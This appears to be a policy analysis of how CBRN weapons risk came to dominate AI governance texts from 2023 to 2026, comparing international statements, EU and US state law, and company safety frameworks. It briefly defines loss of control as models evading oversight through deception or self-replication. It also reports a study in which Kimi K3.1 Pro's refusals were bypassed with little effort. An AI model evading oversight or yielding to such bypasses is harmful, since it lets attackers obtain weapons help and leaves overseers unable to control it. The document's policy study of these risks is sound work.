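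The Seoul text also restates the eight White House commitments in a single sentence, in the original order but without most of the examples. It uses the phrase "severe and novel threats" in place of the five risks that companies had promised in July 2023 to red-team for. The promise to report on a model's limitations no longer mentions fairness and bias, although the text still includes research on "societal risks".

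METR found that eleven of twelve frameworks name weapons, although the Seoul text contains no list of risks. One explanation is that companies copied Anthropic and OpenAI, whose 2023 frameworks already covered CBRN. The commitments also pointed companies toward weapons indirectly, because thresholds were supposed to fit the international agreements that a company's home government had joined and take account of that government's advice where appropriate. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, but no comparable treaty covers a model that escapes human control.

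### What the ministers wrote the next day

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU were more specific on 22 May, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help "non-state actors" to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement does not mention radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or discrimination.

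The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. The UK government presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds, and gave chemical and biological weapons as an example. China did not sign, although Zhipu had signed the companies' promises.

Much of the Seoul statement's language on weapons comes from arms control. The ministers cited the two treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, as well as UN Security Council Resolution 1540, a 2004 resolution that requires countries to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery away from non-state actors. The statement also uses the terms "means of delivery" and "non-state actors". Weapons were easier to write about because governments had already agreed on words for them. The ministers had no such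 precedent for models that act with a high degree of independence, and they stressed the need for more evidence.

### How a phrase passed from Washington to Brussels

Seven months before Seoul, the G7 had published a longer list of risks in its voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code came out on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order. Japan, which held the G7 presidency that year, led the work. Biden's July announcement had promised an international code, and Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the G7 code as building on the White House commitments.

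The wording supports that account. The White House text refers to biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways AI can lower barriers to entry for weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* uses almost the same phrase, but adds nuclear risks and "non-state actors". It also omits a comma, so "design, acquisition" becomes "design acquisition".

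The comma missing from the G7 text is also missing from the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Recital 110, a passage in the law's preamble, lists risks that "international approaches" had identified. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, they include CBRN risks, such as lower barriers to entry for weapons "development, design acquisition, or use". The recital also repeats the G7's phrases about hacking, self-replication, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The EU's drafters were therefore almost certainly working from the G7 text.

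The drafters also seem to have borrowed from the Bletchley declaration. The recital's first concern, misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", matches the declaration's phrase word for word. Recital 110 combines two international texts from the same week, one of which grew out of promises that seven American companies had made in July.

A recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but does not create duties. The duties depend on the definition of "systemic risk" given in the European Commission's *Article 3*. It covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market. The effect can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but the definition does not mention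 weapons.

The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order, and low enough to include GPT-4 if the leaked estimate of its training is right. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The AI Act left the details of how to do this to a code of practice.

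### The four risks that every signatory must assess

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four "specified systemic risks" that these providers must always assess:

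- CBRN: a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to develop or use a weapon, or by making the weapon more harmful.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: a model helps to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

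For CBRN, as for the other three, a signatory has to do the following:

1. Write scenarios of how the model could lead to harm.
2. Gather evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents and interviews with experts, and test the model with state-of-the-art methods. The Code gives uplift studies as one example.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Set measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
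5. Decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.
6. Send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The company must keep monitoring the model after release. It must also give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with as few safeguards as possible, unless the model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe. Companies must show the AI Office their full frameworks but can publish shorter versions.

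This is far more than any government had previously asked a developer to do about weapons. But companies still write their own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable. The Code refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers but does not define "significantly" or set a point of comparison. Companies that measure uplift from different starting points could therefore reach different conclusions about similar models while all following the Code.

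On some points the Code requires more than the companies' own policies. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Anthropic's thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. A company that signs must therefore address radiological and nuclear weapons even if its own framework omits them. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025, three months before the Code made manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must address.

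### Which harms the drafts moved or dropped

In November 2024, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues proposed a longer list in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, with six risks that signatories should treat as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. They asked readers which other risks to add, and how to deal with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and sexual images made without consent.

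The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) separated "selected" risks, which companies would have to assess, from additional risks that companies could identify themselves. The additional risks included privacy violations, surveillance, major accidents, harm from biased or faulty models, and both kinds of sexual images. The drafters said they wanted to make the selected risks clear while leaving companies "significant flexibility" on the rest.

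The table compares the first draft's six risks with the final Code.

| Risk in the first draft | Place in the final Code |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Required, and now covers accidents as well as attacks |
| Cyber offence | Required, but only for large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Loss of control | Required |
| Automated AI research | No longer a separate risk, but a possible cause of loss of control |
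| Persuasion and manipulation | Required, but without the first draft's references to loss of trust in the media or uniform knowledge |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Moved to the optional examples |

By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was no longer on the required list. It is one of the optional examples, along with privacy, public mental health, the environment, freedom of expression and the concentration of power. Signatories still have to use these examples when they draw up a list of possible risks, and then decide which risks are systemic for their model. A company does not have to set tiers for discrimination if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of it, but it can't reach that conclusion about CBRN.

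One possible reason for the change is that the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one. The Code also describes systemic risks as ones that may grow with a model's capabilities, be hard to reverse, and allow a few people to cause disproportionate harm. That description fits biological weapons very well but mostly does not fit bias.

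But the law did not require the drafters to move discrimination. The definition includes harm to fundamental rights, and it counts a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A biased model that employers use across Europe could therefore qualify. Recital 110, which the Code cites for its four risks, also lists harmful bias and discrimination. Discrimination had appeared in every text in the line from the White House to the G7 to the AI Act, so the drafters had as much precedent for requiring it as for CBRN.

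Objections to the emphasis began with the first draft, which still listed discrimination. *EU AI Act*, a commentary published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, warned that heavy spending on some of the listed risks would leave too little for risks with better recent evidence. It also questioned whether testing a model in isolation could address harms that depend on how people use it. The second objection applies more to discrimination than to weapons, because a model's answers about a pathogen are about as dangerous in any product, while bias matters most when someone uses the model to make decisions about people.

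### Who signed the Code, and how the EU enforces it

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that don't sign have to show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Euronews (2025) counted 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Anthropic, Cohere and IBM are also on the European Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the duties on CBRN and loss of control but not those on transparency and copyright.

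Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, called the EU's approach "the wrong path on AI" and complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that go far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta was not necessarily objecting to testing models for weapons risks, since it had signed the White House and Seoul commitments and published its own framework. It must still meet the AI Act's requirements on systemic risk.

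Eight of the sixteen original Seoul signatories are on the Commission's list for the full Code, and xAI is on it for one chapter. The seven missing companies are Meta, G42, Inflection, Naver, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. Some of them may not offer a model in Europe that the safety chapter covers. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral among the Seoul signatories that had not published a framework, but Mistral has signed the Code, which obliges it to write one for any model that carries systemic risk.

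The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and test models itself. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

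By December 2026 these powers were only four months old, very little time for a case to go from a request for documents to a fine. The Commission had also acknowledged that signatories might need time to implement the whole Code. Up to that December, the EU had probably influenced weapons testing more through what companies had agreed to document and report than through the threat of a penalty.

### How California and New York define catastrophe

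California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
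- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition covers a model that only helps someone with CBRN weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts largely on its own. A criminal's use of a model to plan an attack on a power grid would fall outside it, even if the attack did more damage than a CBRN weapon. CBRN weapons are therefore the only area of human misuse that the definition clearly covers.

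The law also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic's 2023 policy had similarly left rival chatbots out of its comparison.

California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Its threshold of 50 people is far below the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's first definition of catastrophe, so smaller attacks would count.

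New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition. "Critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Unlike California's law, this version did not list escape from human control as a separate danger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

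### Which risks each document names

The table gives the harms that each document explicitly mentions. A blank promise to manage "severe risks" does not count.

| Document | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | All but nuclear | Yes | Self-replication only | No | Yes |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Self-replication only | Disinformation | Yes |
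| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology only | Yes | Yes | Disinformation | Yes |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological | No | Yes | Only as a way to evade oversight | No |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disinformation | Yes |
| EU Code, first draft, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
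| EU Code, final, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | Only if the model acts without oversight | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Only as a crime by the model | Only as a crime by the model | No | No |

Some form of weapons risk appears in every row except the Seoul company commitments, although governments were not consistent about which weapons they meant. All the international lists from 2023 include discrimination, but the later texts do not require companies to assess it. Loss of control became more prominent, going from a single phrase about self-replication to a danger with its own definition in EU and California law.

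### How the priority travelled

The priority spread as governments copied one another's texts. The G7 took its phrases from the White House text, and the EU took its own from the G7. Article 56 of the AI Act then made this copying part of the procedure by requiring the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it organizes a code of practice. The Code's drafters cited those approaches as a basis for their four risks, so officials who wanted CBRN in the Code did not have to prove the danger again.

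Copying explains how CBRN reached the EU's drafters, but not why they kept it and moved discrimination. The companies' frameworks probably influenced that choice. The Code has the same main parts as the frameworks that METR compared, including capability tests and conditions for stopping. Its drafters listed "industry best practice" among their influences, and their risk tiers closely resemble the capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Such tiers suit risks that rise with a model's abilities, so borrowing the method also made it easier to keep the risks that companies had designed it for.

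The Code then influenced companies in turn. An example framework from METR (2025), which combines the Code with common elements of company policies, uses the Code's four risks as its main categories. A developer that starts from this template will cover CBRN even if it had not previously focused on weapons risks.

Some people also worked on several of the documents. Yoshua Bengio, who led the Code's working group on technical safeguards, chaired the international scientific report that the Seoul ministers welcomed. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of the Code, had helped to set up the UK AI Safety Institute. Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair, worked at GovAI, which had studied and commented on company frameworks. But Marietje Schaake, who also chaired a working group, had reported at Bletchley that frontier AI already threatened democracy and human rights. This overlap can explain how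 ideas spread between the documents, but it does not show that all the drafters wanted weapons to be the top priority.

There is less evidence of the influence of security advice, since governments seldom publish it. The clearest sign is how the G7 revised the White House phrase. It added "nuclear", which completed the standard military grouping, and "non-state actors", a term from counterterrorism policy. The Seoul ministers went further and cited the weapons treaties. Neither change reflects the companies' interests, because Anthropic and OpenAI were most worried about biology.

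## What happened after Washington revoked the order?

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The following months are a rough test of whether federal pressure had kept developers focused on CBRN risks. If it had, they should have done less work on those risks once the pressure eased. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had led the work, did more. Much else was changing at the time, which limits how much this proves.

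### What the revocation removed

Biden's order had only required developers to report the safety tests they chose to run, so revoking it removed less than some accounts suggest. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed another order on AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, describes that later order as having effectively ended safety testing requirements. Companies no longer had to answer a mandatory questionnaire, and the White House no longer cared about the answers.

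The administration's attitude changed more sharply. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A company that tested for weapons risks mainly to please Washington would have had little reason to continue.

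### How federal biosecurity policy stalled

The administration continued to work on biosecurity. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on biological research, directing agencies to revise or replace two Biden policies, one on screening DNA orders and one on risky pathogen research. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, welcomed the plan to strengthen screening. NTI was most concerned about the order's pause on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens to study them. The term is loosely defined, and NTI feared that a broad reading could stop work that protects the public.

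The new screening policy was due in August 2025 and came out 15 months late. In the meantime, the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) described the old framework as revoked and screening as voluntary, although ASPR listed the framework only as due for revision or replacement. The major American sellers still screened orders, but many others did not. In 2024, OSTP had presented screening as an effective, targeted measure against the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology, so the lapse affected one of the few federal defenses that didn't depend on AI companies.

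Many of the people who might have written the replacement had left. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 White House staff worked on biological security, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The team shrank after Trump returned to office, and three former officials said that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. The White House also removed all staff from its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in 2026.

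This account relies on former officials who spoke anonymously, though the White House did not address the Post's questions about staffing. Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* repeats the Post's figure of 30. Spending fell much less than staffing. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that spending peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, although the administration had proposed further cuts.

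A White House official told the Post that Biden's screening policy had been inadequate and technically limited, and that the administration had spent over a year developing something stronger, including in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan supports that reply. It called for every institution with federal research funding to buy from DNA sellers that screen orders and verify customers, and for enforcement that did not depend on voluntary attestation. It also called for a way for sellers to share data about suspicious customers, and for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers.

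Hopkins points out in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that the funding condition matched one in Trump's May 2025 order, which had renewed one from Biden's revoked order. Hopkins works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had recommended several of the plan's provisions. The center wanted CAISI to concentrate on risks that could cause a pandemic, because it would be hard to afford the dozens of tests for lesser dangers that companies were already running. None of this required companies to submit models, because CAISI works through voluntary agreements.

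### What companies did in the same period

Within six months of the revocation, Anthropic and OpenAI had put their stronger weapons safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent as a precaution. Neither had firm evidence that its model needed them, so both could have justified waiting. OpenAI also raised the subject with officials, as a company had done in 2023. It briefed the administration on its models' growing biological capabilities, and in July 2025 it brought more than 50 government experts to San Francisco to discuss using its systems for biological defense.

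The safeguards expanded so much in 2026 that Anthropic had to loosen Fable 5's biology blocks that August. Researchers who used the model had pressed for the change, and there is no sign that federal policy played a part. In September, Anthropic found that its newest model could help a novice, which gave the safeguards a firmer basis. OpenAI was offering up to $50,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biology safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

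Anthropic also continued to raise the subject publicly. In September 2026, it disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models and banned the accounts (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*). The Congressional Research Service adds that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not allege that they intended harm. Around the same time, Dario Amodei urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

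The companies did trim their lists of risks, and what they dropped is better evidence of government influence than their safeguards are. By July 2025, OpenAI no longer had separate categories for persuasion or for radiological and nuclear weapons. All of these returned in its May 2026 document on California and EU rules, which was written with regulators in mind and covers the same four risks as the EU Code of Practice.

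Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for government regulation name biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. So these two companies kept biological weapons on their lists when the choice was theirs. The full CBRN category remained mainly where a law or code called for it.

### Why federal review returned for hacking but not biology

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only about 50 organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, Mythos was the first model to cause panic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched its abilities. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models early. CIO Dive reported that an early plan for a new executive order would have allowed a government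 review of up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought was too long.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with four parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
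2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that it does not authorize any licensing or preclearance requirement. The order doesn't mention biology. A model qualifies for review only through its hacking ability, so one that gave real help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. Biden's definition of a dangerous model had covered both abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the new order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning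 protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

The most likely reason for the omission is that officials could see the hacking for themselves, while the biological danger still depended on forecasts and on someone doing difficult laboratory work. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Federal pressure on developers did return, but over hacking. That summer, an alarmed Washington made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

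### The request for mandatory DNA screening

In the same week as the order, the heads of four AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders and customers. The proposal also covered equipment for making DNA. The four were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organized the letter, and other signatories included scientists, biotechnology developers and some members of the DNA sellers' industry group. The letter warned that the lack of knowledge that had kept bad actors from biological weapons might "meaningfully erode".

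The request put little burden on the AI companies, because the law would bind DNA sellers. OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, a program that gives trusted users a model for biological defense, on the day the letter came out. mattsbiodefense called this a coordinated publicity moment and said AI companies were selling an antidote to their own poison, but still thought the request sensible. Sellers that already screen had a commercial reason to support the request, since they compete with firms that save money by not screening.

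Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum behind screening to bipartisan security concerns, industry support for binding rules and biosecurity incidents, but lists congressional gridlock as an obstacle. Panjabi noted in October that the Senate's screening bill had not moved since January.

### What Washington did from July to November 2026

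In July 2026, the White House released the research policy that the May 2025 order had called for. It covers projects that would create or modify certain dangerous agents, including agents designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, such as building a biological AI model, unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern.

The Post reported in August that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. Politico reported the same month that the White House was starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a top health department official.

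On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight of risks including biosecurity. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

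Panjabi, who served under Biden, objected that companies could still decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk was serious enough to act on. He proposed that governments agree in advance on warning signs and a response to each. One sign would be evidence that AI had helped someone without advanced training overcome experimental problems that used to require an expert. He thought spotting it would take independent testing before release, because company disclosures would not be enough.

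The overdue DNA screening policy appeared on 5 November. The table compares it with Biden's framework, using NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* for the new rules.

| | Framework of 2024 | Policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
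| Shortest order to screen | 200 nucleotides, dropping to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides, with the policy in full force in October 2027 |
| Proof that a seller screens | The seller's own certification | Screening systems that NIST has verified, and a public list of approved sellers |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Makers build in screening and track users | The machine must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorized, with limited offline use |
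| Reports of suspicious orders | From sellers | From sellers and directly from the screening systems |

The new policy is stricter, which supports the administration's claim that it was improving on Biden's version. Researchers who violate it can lose their funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution. But replacing the old framework caused a delay, and sellers might otherwise have been screening the shorter orders a year earlier. Like the old framework, the policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and a later administration can rewrite it. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House one and pass a law covering all sellers early in its next term, which starts in January 2027.

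The policy imposes duties on DNA sellers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. The other federal measures on biology since January 2025 either bind someone else or are voluntary for developers.

### How much the test shows

Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards that annoyed paying customers even though Washington was not demanding them, which suggests that federal pressure was not what sustained the companies' work on biology. The priority weakened most inside the government, which lost staff and had no settled screening policy for well over a year.

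Even after Washington revoked the order, developers always faced pressure from at least one government. Anthropic probably prepared the Opus 4 safeguards well before January 2025, so they may reflect decisions it made while Biden was in office. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent comes closest to a decision made without government pressure, but it came in the same month that the EU published its Code, which OpenAI later signed.

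Models also became more capable. Both companies had promised stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, so they would have added safeguards even if concern had stayed level or fallen a little. Looser promises would be a better sign of falling concern, and Anthropic did loosen its promises in February 2026. That change was not specific to weapons, but the lack of a federal rule may have contributed to it, because a company has less reason to hedge its promises when it expects its rivals to face the same limits.

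Removing a reporting duty also can't show what would happen if a government withdrew a binding requirement to test.

Anthropic and OpenAI had started testing for weapons risks before any government asked, so they were the companies least likely to stop when Washington revoked the order. Their behavior is a poor guide to that of developers that started later or never did. In July 2026, OpenAI said its tests of leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, indicated that they lacked the same kinds of biological protections. OpenAI competes with the developers of those models, so it has an interest in the finding. If the finding is right, concern about these risks has not spread to every capable developer on its own.

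## What would have been neglected without government pressure?

Governments pressed AI companies at different times, and some companies faced almost no pressure. Comparing them gives a rough idea of what companies would have neglected without it, though no one can know what would have happened in 2023 without White House pressure.

### Which companies moved before they had promised anything

OpenAI and Anthropic tested chatbots for weapons risks before they promised anything to a government. Meta did too, at least to some extent. Its paper on Llama 2, published on 18 July 2023, three days before the White House ceremony, reported tests of whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta called the findings marginal and gave no details, so outsiders couldn't judge how thorough the tests were. Meta may also have known by then what the White House wanted,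 because officials had been talking to other developers since May.

The table compares the companies by date. The third column gives each company's earliest promise to a government, made at the White House or at Bletchley Park.

| Company | First published weapons tests | First promise | First safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
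| Meta | July 2023 | July 2023 | February 2025 |
| Google | By the end of 2024 | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Amazon | December 2024 | July 2023 | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | None for its flagship by the end of 2024 | July 2023 | February 2025 |
| xAI | August 2025 | November 2023 | Draft in February 2025, final in August 2025 |
| Mistral | None found | November 2023 | None by December 2025 |

Half of the twelve frameworks that METR counted came out around the same deadline. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish theirs by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published in the first half of that month, and xAI issued a draft. Imitation of Anthropic and OpenAI does not explain why these six companies released them at about the same time.

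The best evidence that some developers would have addressed these weapons without government pressure is Magic, an American start-up. In July 2024 it published its own policy, which promised to watch for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons. It didn't join the Seoul commitments until February 2025. The example of larger developers was enough to lead at least one small company to adopt such a policy.

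The deadline had less effect on the tests themselves, since Google, Meta and Amazon had all published some results from weapons-related tests before February 2025. The Seoul commitments mainly led each of them to write a rule for acting on the results.

xAI took longer. It missed its own date for finishing the framework, then published the final version in August 2025, along with biology results for its Grok 4 model. It had just signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began that month, so European law is a plausible cause. The document did not stay fixed, either. As mattsbiodefense reports, a watchdog group called the Midas Project found that xAI had edited the framework between December 2025 and June 2026 to remove the phrase "catastrophic risk".

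Mistral signed the same Seoul text but missed the deadline. Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), a blog post, cites an Epoch AI review of eight developers, which found that Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed no biology tests. The finding is out of date for xAI, and a company can test without publishing. Still, the voluntary promise seems to have influenced companies that were already inclined to do the work or cared about their reputation in Washington, but to have had little effect on Mistral.

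### Developers outside the pressure

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three Chinese developers of downloadable models, signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. In February 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's model was among the worst Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against providing information useful for biological weapons. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* quotes the remark without mentioning that Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

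OpenAI's July 2026 finding on Chinese models also came from a competitor, but others have found much the same. CAISI, the US government's testing center, examined GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and concluded that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Legitimate scientists also perform dual-use tasks, so refusing none of them is less alarming than helping with openly malicious requests.

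The broadest comparison is *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, in which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts: 249 on information that a model should give nobody, 149 on research that it should discuss only with verified scientists, and 144 on harmless biology. The most cautious model refused almost all the prompts in the first two groups, and the least cautious refused under 10%. The best model with downloadable weights refused less than half. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions.

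These results fit two explanations that are hard to separate. Chinese developers faced little pressure from Washington or London, and they also tend to publish their weights. Publishing weights gives a company less reason to invest in refusals, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get around them, as NIST (2026) noted in its summary of the GLM-5.2 tests. SecureBio's finding covers downloadable models in general, so openness probably explains a good part of the gap.

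Z.ai also doesn't fit a simple comparison between companies under pressure and companies outside it. Under its earlier name, Zhipu, it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but two years later its model still refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks. The company has acted on hacking, the danger that had also alarmed Washington in spring 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

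By November 2026, Moonshot had evidently trained its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to refuse dangerous requests, though it had made no promise to the American or British government. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The researchers then bypassed the refusals with little effort, and the model gave harmful help on as many as 99.4% of requests. Safeguards that withstand a determined user are still found mainly at a few American companies.

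Chinese developers knew how to filter chatbot answers, and they did so where their government enforced rules. Since 2023, China's rules on generative AI have required companies to keep politically forbidden content out of their chatbots' answers, and the companies have built filters to comply.

### Chinese frameworks that name biological weapons

Concern about biological misuse also appears in documents written in China, which suggests that it isn't only a product of American and British pressure. In September 2024, a Chinese government standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that lists weapons among the dangers of misuse. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing frontier risks, with biological and chemical misuse among its main categories.

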